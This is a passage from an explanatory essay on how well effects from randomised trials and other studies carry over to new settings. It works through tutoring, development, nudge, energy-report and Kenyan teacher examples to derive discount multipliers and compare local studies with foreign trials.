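Egami and Hartman's distinction between populations and contexts also shows when reweighting cannot help. An analyst can reweight the first city's pupils by whether they were behind, because the trial included both groups. But none of those pupils had the free after-school lessons that the second city offers, so reweighting cannot account for the lessons, and the official must find other evidence about them or guess. The same is true if the second city would use different tutors or cares about a different outcome. Egami and Hartman offer no general way to predict the size of an effect in those cases without very strong assumptions, and they advise researchers to make the treatment and outcome realistic when designing the trial.

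Analysts may also misidentify the modifiers. In a trial of 1,600 pupils split evenly into two subgroups, the standard error of the difference between the subgroups' effects is 0.10, twice that of the average effect. A gap of 0.40 would be easy to detect, but a real gap of 0.10 would usually look like chance. An analyst who compares enough features will also find some large gaps that arise by chance, and adjusting for one of those makes the prediction worse. A good causal story is not enough to prevent these mistakes, as GiveWell found when its adjustments failed to predict the results of the vitamin A trials.

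The official can combine a well-supported adjustment with a statistical discount for the differences it doesn't explain. For a city with 20 percent of pupils behind, the adjusted estimate is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.058. If unexplained differences between cities have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.05, the standard error rises to 0.09 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.36. If τ is still 0.10 after the adjustment, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.48. The adjustment changes the estimate in both cases, but it makes the prediction more certain only if pupils' starting levels explain a good part of why tutoring works better in some cities than in others.

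## How much effects have been found to differ between settings

The second city's forecast depends on how much tutoring effects vary between places (τ), and one trial is not enough to estimate that. Researchers have measured this variation for other treatments, including anti-poverty programmes, survey experiments and letters from government offices. Their results give some idea of which discounts are realistic.

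Converting the variation into a multiplier makes these results easier to compare with the penalties for congruence levels. Suppose the true effects of one type of programme average μ across settings, with a standard deviation of τ. An analyst picks a setting at random and multiplies its effect by a fixed number to predict the effect in another. The number that gives the smallest average squared error is

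multiplier = μ² / (μ² + τ²)

If the effects follow a bell curve, the ratio of τ to μ also determines how often a setting has an effect in the usual direction.

| Multiplier | τ divided by the average effect | Settings with an effect in the usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 99.9 percent |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 89 percent |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 63 percent |

Gilda and Gilda apply their penalties to reliability scores, not effects. If "different context" meant keeping 60 percent of an effect, that penalty would suit programmes whose effects reverse in about one setting in nine.

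### Development programmes

The economist Eva Vivalt founded AidGrade, a research organisation, to collect evaluations of programmes in poor countries. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*, report that the collection has 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme. Vivalt grouped the results by programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and fitted a hierarchical model to each group to see how well its results would predict the effect of a similar programme elsewhere.

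*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2019), a set of conference slides, reports that for the median pair, a prediction about another study had the right sign 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The median error was 2.15 times the average effect. These two figures are nearly the same finding, because if τ is 2.15 times the average effect, about 68 percent of settings will have an effect in the usual direction. The implied multiplier is 0.18.

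The published figures are worse. Collins's *Generalisability* reports 61 percent for the sign and 249 percent for the error, which imply multipliers of about 0.07 and 0.14.

Some programmes are much more predictable than this. Vivalt could predict the sign of the effect at least 90 percent of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on enrolment and text-message reminders on attendance, which implies a multiplier of at least 0.62. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, predictions of the sign were right only slightly more than 50 percent of the time. Predictability depends on the size of the average effect as well as the spread. Predictions had the right sign 98 percent of the time for pairs with a large average and a small spread, but 53 percent of the time for pairs with a small average and a large spread.

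Vivalt's other summaries give smaller errors. In the 2018 interview, the typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100 percent. An earlier blog post, *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us…*, put the median gap at a little under 50 percent and the mean gap at about 80 percent. Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure, since a root-mean-square error gives large misses much more weight than a median does. In a comment on the forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development…*, Vivalt explains that she was reluctant to give an interviewer one number for how far results carry over because the unexplained variation depends on the units and on the model used to explain it.

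In a 2014 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Everyone in development economics should read this paper* (2014), Vivalt regressed each study's result on the combined result of the other studies of the same programme and outcome. The coefficient was 0.6 to 0.7, which is closer to a conventional discount. An analyst could therefore predict a new result by taking about two-thirds of the combined one. This multiplier is much higher than 0.18 because averaging several studies removes some of the peculiarities of each place. With *k* source studies, the multiplier is μ² / (μ² + τ²/*k*). If τ is 2.15 times the average effect, it rises from 0.18 with one study to 0.52 with five and 0.68 with ten. But the combined results explained very little of the variation between studies, so even the best multiplier would leave most predictions far from the truth.

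According to the same forum post, the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks the problem is much less serious than Vivalt does and is not convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it. One reason for doubt is that programmes with the same name can differ. Two cash-transfer programmes, for example, may pay different amounts, impose different conditions and employ different staff. Vivalt's τ includes the variation these differences cause, so it probably overstates how much the effect of an identical programme would vary between places.

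### Sampling error and real differences

Study results also differ from one another more than the true effects do. Suppose tutoring raised scores by exactly 0.10 standard deviations in every city, and each city ran a trial with a standard error of 0.10. About one trial in six would show a loss, and two trials chosen at random would disagree about the direction 27 percent of the time. A reader might conclude that tutoring helps in some cities and harms in others, when all the variation came from the samples. In general,

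variance of the estimates = τ² + average sampling variance

Vivalt estimates that sampling error accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in the development results. Removing it would reduce the standard deviation by about 5 percent, so her findings don't depend much on this correction.

By contrast, the economist Rachael Meager found only moderate variation between settings in the effects of microcredit. She combined household data from seven randomised trials of small loans and summarised the results in VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019). On average, about 60 percent of the apparent variation between the trials was sampling error, and removing it reduces the standard deviation by 37 percent. Meager concludes that the worst fears about applying these trials elsewhere were unfounded.

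The share of variation due to sampling error depends on how precise the studies are as well as on τ, so the gap between 9 and 60 percent does not mean that microcredit's true effects are unusually stable. In Vivalt's data, pairs with larger average samples tended to have a smaller share of sampling error, as one would expect even if τ were the same. An official making a forecast therefore needs τ itself, in the units of the outcome. The 60 percent figure depends partly on the microcredit samples, so the official could not assume that the same share of the variation in tutoring results was noise.

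Meager's finding is also compatible with Vivalt's poor success at predicting the sign of microfinance results. Meager puts the average effect at around 7 percent of the control group's average, with a reasonable chance that it is zero. With an average that small, even modest variation between settings can change the sign. The seven trials are a fairly dependable guide to whether loans will transform borrowers' lives (they probably won't), but not to whether average profits will rise or fall slightly in a particular country.

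Meager found that economic features such as interest rates predicted the differences between trials better than study design did. But she warns that there are more than seven important features and only seven trials. The same shortage of sites limits Boyarsky and colleagues' predictions for Bosnia. The evidence from individual households is firmer. Microcredit often had no effect on households that had never run a business. For households that had, the effect was larger on average but also varied more between places.

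Small trials can hide differences between settings as well as exaggerate them. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, describes the American job-training evaluations of the 1980s and 1990s, for which 200 training centres were approached and 16 agreed to take part. The samples averaged 270 people per centre, and later analysts could not rule out that training had the same effect at every centre. A sample of 270, with half the people in each group, gives a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations. Differences of 0.10 between centres would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the result is weak evidence about whether such differences existed.

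### Experiments that keep the treatment the same

Effects vary much less when researchers repeat the same treatment. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) took 27 survey experiments that other researchers had run on nationally representative samples and repeated them with people recruited online, who are usually not representative of the population. Across 101,745 responses, the two sets of results matched very closely. Coppock and colleagues attribute this to low variation in how people respond to treatments of this kind, rather than to similarity between the samples.

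Sampling error in the old results can make effects seem to transfer less well than they do. If an analyst plots the new results against the old ones and fits an ordinary regression line, this error makes the line too flat. Suppose the effects are identical in both samples and a fifth of the variation in the old results is noise. The slope will be about 0.8, and the analyst may conclude that moving to a new sample shrinks the effect by 20 percent. Coppock and colleagues avoided this mistake by using Deming regression, which allows for error in both sets of results. The same flattening may partly explain Vivalt's coefficient of 0.6 to 0.7.

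Many Labs 2, a 2018 project, repeated 28 psychology experiments with about 15,000 people in laboratories across 36 countries and territories. Only one of the 28 effects had a τ above 0.20 standard deviations. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original publications. If the new locations had caused that drop, the replications should also have differed a lot from one another. More likely, many of the original figures were too high even for their own settings. Treating the ratio of these medians, 0.25, as a multiplier for external validity would correct for the wrong problem and lead to discounting a good replication for no reason.

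These experiments provide the best support for a small discount, but their conditions favoured similar results across settings, because a survey question is the same wherever someone reads it. The second city's tutoring programme has to recruit tutors, schedule lessons and get pupils to attend, and each of these can go differently than it did in the first city.

### From trials to routine use

#### Nudges in journals and in government

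Nudges are small changes to how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge experiments published in academic journals with 126 trials that two American government "nudge units" ran on 23 million people. The average nudge increased the share of people taking the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the published experiments and 1.4 points in the government trials.

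The government result of 1.4 points is 0.16 times the journal average of 8.7 points, but most of the gap is unrelated to transfer between settings. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Different kinds of nudge account for most of the rest. Removing 70 percent of the 7.3-point gap lowers the journal average to about 3.6 points, which raises the multiplier to about 0.4.

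Selective publication matters a lot here because the journal trials were small. In DellaVigna and Linos (2020), a working-paper version, the median journal trial had 484 people per treatment and could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, while the median government trial had 10,006 and could detect effects of 0.8 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers published only about a tenth of the trials without significant results, whereas the nudge units supplied all their trials.

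The 70 percent is uncertain. The working paper concluded that selective publication could explain the whole gap, but also that differences in the nudges and trials could explain two-thirds of it on their own. The explanations overlap because researchers tend to test face-to-face nudges on small groups, and those nudges may really work better. After correcting for selective publication, the working paper put the average effect in journals at 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9 and a 95 percent interval from slightly below zero to about 7 points. The multiplier of 0.4 is therefore very rough. It also reflects more than a change of setting, since the government trials did not repeat the published nudges.

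The raw multiplier also depends on the scale. The journal nudges increased take-up by 33.4 percent of its usual level and the government nudges by 8.0 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.24 instead of 0.16.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to guess both averages. The median guesses were 6 points for journals and 4 for government, which amounts to discounting the journal effect by a third. People who worked professionally on nudges came closer, with a median guess of 1.95 for the government trials. Their experience of ordinary government projects was apparently a better guide than a moderate discount on the published results.

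#### Energy reports that started in the best places

Allcott's study avoids the problem of unpublished trials because one company, Opower, supplied results from every site. Opower posts households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to use less. By February 2013, it had run 111 randomised trials with 58 American utilities and 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101.

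Predictions from the first ten trials were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of energy use, even though those trials covered 508,000 households across the country and Allcott could adjust for many differences between their customers and later ones. For a national programme, that error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity at retail prices. Press reports at the time put the savings at around 2 percent. If the prediction had been 2 percent, the same error would mean that the later sites averaged 1.3 to 1.6 percent, a multiplier of 0.67 to 0.80.

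The early sites were unusually promising. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with households that used a lot of energy, then extended the reports to households with less to save. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and got weaker results. None of this required anyone to hide a failure or run a bad trial, and starting with the most responsive customers is sensible when a programme is small.

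An even earlier experiment gives a larger discount. Researchers hung comparisons with neighbours on about 300 doors in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten programmes. That implies a multiplier of 0.17 to 0.33, although Opower sent its messages by post instead of delivering them by hand.

Adding more trials does not remove this kind of error if sites still choose whether to take part. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials can give an unbiased prediction for the whole country. Trials could also understate the effect elsewhere, because an organisation that is keen to test new ideas may already run several good programmes, leaving less for another one to improve. For tutoring, the second city should find out why the first city ran a trial. If officials there chose schools whose head teachers were eager to take part, an average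 school will probably gain less.

#### The same teachers' contract under two employers

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi et al., 2018) shows the risk of judging how similar two settings are by place. The researchers studied 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. They randomly chose 64 to receive an extra teacher employed on a fixed-term contract by the charity World Vision, 64 to receive one employed by the government, and 64 to receive none. The contracts and timetable were the same for both employers.

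The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's had no detectable effect. A rater comparing the two groups would have seen the same country, kind of school, contract and year, and would probably have chosen CL3 or CL2. The penalty would have been 10 points at most, which is too small to reflect the difference in results.

Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues instead point to politics and administration. The government was about to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers on government contracts may therefore have stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their pay, and schools where pay was late tended to improve less. Bold and colleagues call this part of their evidence tentative.

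Scores rose more, by 0.4 standard deviations, in versions of the programme where teachers received a higher salary and parents were trained to supervise them. But each combination of employer, salary, hiring method and training covered only 4 to 12 schools, so the comparisons are imprecise. The government later left out the features that had produced the largest gains. Bold and colleagues also cite mass deworming as a charity programme that governments did expand successfully, so neither zero nor one is the right multiplier for every government programme.

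The Kenyan result fits a wider pattern. Vivalt (2020) found smaller effects in government programmes than in those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. In the 2019 slides, the estimated effect was 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations lower for government programmes. Deducting that much would leave most of the tutoring trial's 0.30 but remove nearly half of a gain like the one in Kenya.

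### Whether similar settings predict better

Congruence levels are based on the assumption that evidence from similar settings gives better predictions. The clearest test of this uses a natural experiment that has happened in every country. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and because a child's sex is random, researchers can compare these families with others. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015) used censuses from around the world going back to 1960 to measure how having two first children of the same sex affected family size and mothers' employment. It then used the results from some countries and years to predict those in others.

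Prediction errors were smaller when two settings were closer in geography, education, calendar year and mothers' employment. Accounting for features of countries reduced the errors more than accounting for features of individual women. These findings support the basic idea of grading contexts, and suggest that raters should consider more than whether the people are alike.

Dehejia and colleagues also found that when they extrapolated from all the available settings regardless of fit, the error did not steadily approach zero as settings were added. The error did approach zero steadily when they used the best-matched setting for each prediction, although it remained large relative to the effect. A follow-up, *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation*, made similar comparisons in 139 censuses, estimating the effect of an extra child on mothers' work. It found that predictions were reasonably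 good with enough reference data but depended on how similar the settings were.

Vivalt found almost no benefit from geographical closeness in development programmes. In her forum comment, she says that a result from Kenya does not predict other results from Kenya very well. In the slides, average effects in East Asia, Latin America and South Asia were within about 0.02 standard deviations of the reference region's, but effects in the Middle East and North Africa were 0.19 standard deviations higher.

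These findings can be reconciled by considering how much each treatment varies within a country. Having two boys is the same "treatment" in Kenya and Korea, so differences between countries account for much of the variation in its effects. The effects of a school programme depend on who runs it and how well, which can vary as much within a country as between countries. Vivalt suspects that small details of delivery often matter more than the setting, though she says she lacks convincing evidence. The Kenyan teachers are a good example of the pattern she suspects.

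Other recorded features explained only a little of the variation. Vivalt looked for the single characteristic that best explained the differences within each of ten pairs of programmes and outcomes. Accounting for it typically reduced τ² by about 9 percent, and in two pairs τ² rose slightly. For cash transfers and enrolment, which had 36 results, τ fell from about 3.2 percentage points to 2.8. The largest reduction in τ² was 72 percent, for deworming and children's weight for their height. But that pair had only five results, and picking the best of several characteristics will often produce a good fit by chance.

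Choosing where to run trials is a related problem. *AExGym* (2024), a set of test problems for adaptive experiments, includes one based on Meager's microcredit data. An algorithm chose sites by their features, then used the results to predict whether microcredit would help or harm at the others. Its predictions were worse than those made from randomly chosen sites. With so few sites and effects so close to zero, this is weak evidence against using similarity in general, but it shows that recorded features can be the wrong ones. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a more focused approach: researchers first state how they expect the target population to differ, then choose sites with that difference in mind. A city worried about having less experienced tutors, for example, would want trials from places with such tutors, even if those places were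 otherwise unlike it.

### A weaker local study or a stronger foreign one

A city may have to choose between a good trial of tutoring from elsewhere and a simple comparison of its own tutored and untutored pupils. The local comparison has no mismatch of setting, but the pupils who chose tutoring may have been more motivated from the start. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) compared these two kinds of evidence for microcredit, migration and education, and found that non-experimental evidence from the target setting had a lower average squared error than experiments from other settings. The main reason is that the size of effects depends on context, which is the subject of their earlier paper, *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013).

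Pritchett (2021) found that estimating the effect of private schooling on learning only from rigorous studies done elsewhere gave a typical error three times as large as using each country's own biased estimate. Pritchett (2023) extended the argument to 29 countries for private schooling and 42 for the effect of migration on wages.

The tutoring example shows when the local study should win. If τ is 0.10, the first city's trial predicts the effect in the second with a standard error of 0.15. A local comparison with a sampling error of 0.05 will be more accurate on average if its bias is smaller than

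√(0.15² − 0.05²) = 0.14

Motivated pupils might easily have done 0.14 standard deviations better without any tutoring, so the choice between the foreign trial and the local study is close. If τ were 0.05, the limit would be only 0.07, and the foreign trial would probably be the better guide. If τ were 0.20, the limit would be 0.28, and even a rather poor local study could be better.

Allcott found the opposite for Opower's energy reports. Trials from other sites predicted too large an effect, but they were still more informative than non-experimental estimates from the same site. The reports reduce energy use by around 2 percent, so even a small difference between households that receive them and households that don't can outweigh the effect. Migration and schooling can change wages and test scores by much more, and by amounts that vary a lot between countries.

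Pritchett's comparison also depends on how he estimates the true effect. Not every one of the 29 countries has a large trial of private schooling that would measure it directly, and the threefold difference holds only under what he calls plausible assumptions. If the local estimates are more biased than he assumes, their advantage shrinks. Still, his results count against any rule that automatically ranks a foreign trial above local data. A city with both should combine them, allowing for bias in the local data and for differences between the city and the trial's setting.

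### Public benchmarks and in-house tests

All these studies concern people, so they cannot show whether 40 points is the right penalty for an external software benchmark, but such benchmarks are likely to have some of the same problems. A vendor that publishes only its best results creates the same bias as a journal that prefers significant ones. A benchmark run on hardware that suits the product resembles Opower's early sites, and a system tuned by its own engineers resembles a programme run by an enthusiastic charity.

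A software team could measure its own discount by recording the published result and its in-house result for each system it adopts. Suppose the published speed gains for ten upgrades averaged 40 percent, and the gains on the team's servers averaged 24 percent. The team would then multiply published gains by 0.6 to predict its own. It should also record how far each upgrade's actual gain was from that prediction. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a published gain of 40 percent will usually mean an actual gain of 14 to 34 percent, and the benchmark is useful. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the range is from a 15 percent loss to a 63 percent gain, and the team needs to run its own test whatever the multiplier is.

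The ten upgrades would also be a selected group, because the team adopted them after seeing good benchmark results. To learn how well poor benchmark results predict poor performance, the team would have to test a few systems it would normally reject.

### Comparison with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1

The next table collects the rough multipliers. They come from different calculations, and several include changes to the programme as well as the setting.

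| Evidence | What changed | Rough multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments (Coppock and colleagues) | How researchers recruited people | Near 1 |
| Energy reports, early to later sites (Allcott) | Utilities and customers | 0.67–0.80, if the prediction was 2 percent |
| Bed nets, cash transfers and text reminders, for one outcome each (Vivalt) | Place and programme details | At least 0.62 |
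| Nudges, after removing publication bias (DellaVigna and Linos) | Type of nudge and organisation | About 0.4 |
| Median development programme, one study to another (Vivalt) | Place and programme details | 0.07–0.18 |
| Contract teachers (Bold and colleagues) | Employer | About 0 |

A multiplier of 0.9 is reasonable for survey experiments, where the treatment stays the same and only the people change. One near 0.6 suits the energy reports and the more predictable development programmes. The 0.1 multiplier for an unrelated domain is close to what Vivalt's figures imply for two studies of the *same* type of programme. GiveWell's median estimate for vitamin A is also near the low end, at about a fifth of the trial average.

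The order of the table does not follow the apparent similarity of the settings. The Kenyan schools were the most closely matched but had the lowest multiplier. The change there was the employer, and a scale that grades the general resemblance of two contexts gives that no special weight.

No fixed multiplier could suit all these cases, because the right one depends on both the average effect and how much effects vary. If τ is 0.10, the multiplier is 0.9 for a programme with an average effect of 0.30 and 0.5 for one with an average effect of 0.10. The multiplier also rises with the number of source studies, as in Vivalt's data, so a single trial needs a larger discount than a summary of ten trials, even if they come from equally distant places.

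Using a multiplier below 1 also means assuming that the source result is more likely to be too high than too low, which is usually sensible for a single striking result. But some programmes teach children at the level they have reached instead of the level of their school year, an approach that influenced Chicago's tutoring, and estimates of their effects differ by a factor of about ten (Pritchett, 2023). A city would need a multiplier of about 0.1 to predict the smallest estimate from the largest, and about 10 to do the reverse.

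For the official in the second city, the answer depends largely on which studies tutoring is compared with. With no prior view of the average effect, the trial justified adopting tutoring only if τ was below about 0.16. Most of the psychology experiments in Many Labs 2 would meet that limit. But if tutoring effects average 0.30 and vary as much as those of Vivalt's median programme, τ would be about 0.65. Even if they were as predictable as she found the effects of bed nets and cash transfers to be, τ could be as high as 0.23. The development programmes are probably the better comparison because tutoring depends on staff and organisation. The official would therefore need evidence from other tutoring trials to justify a τ as low as 0.10.
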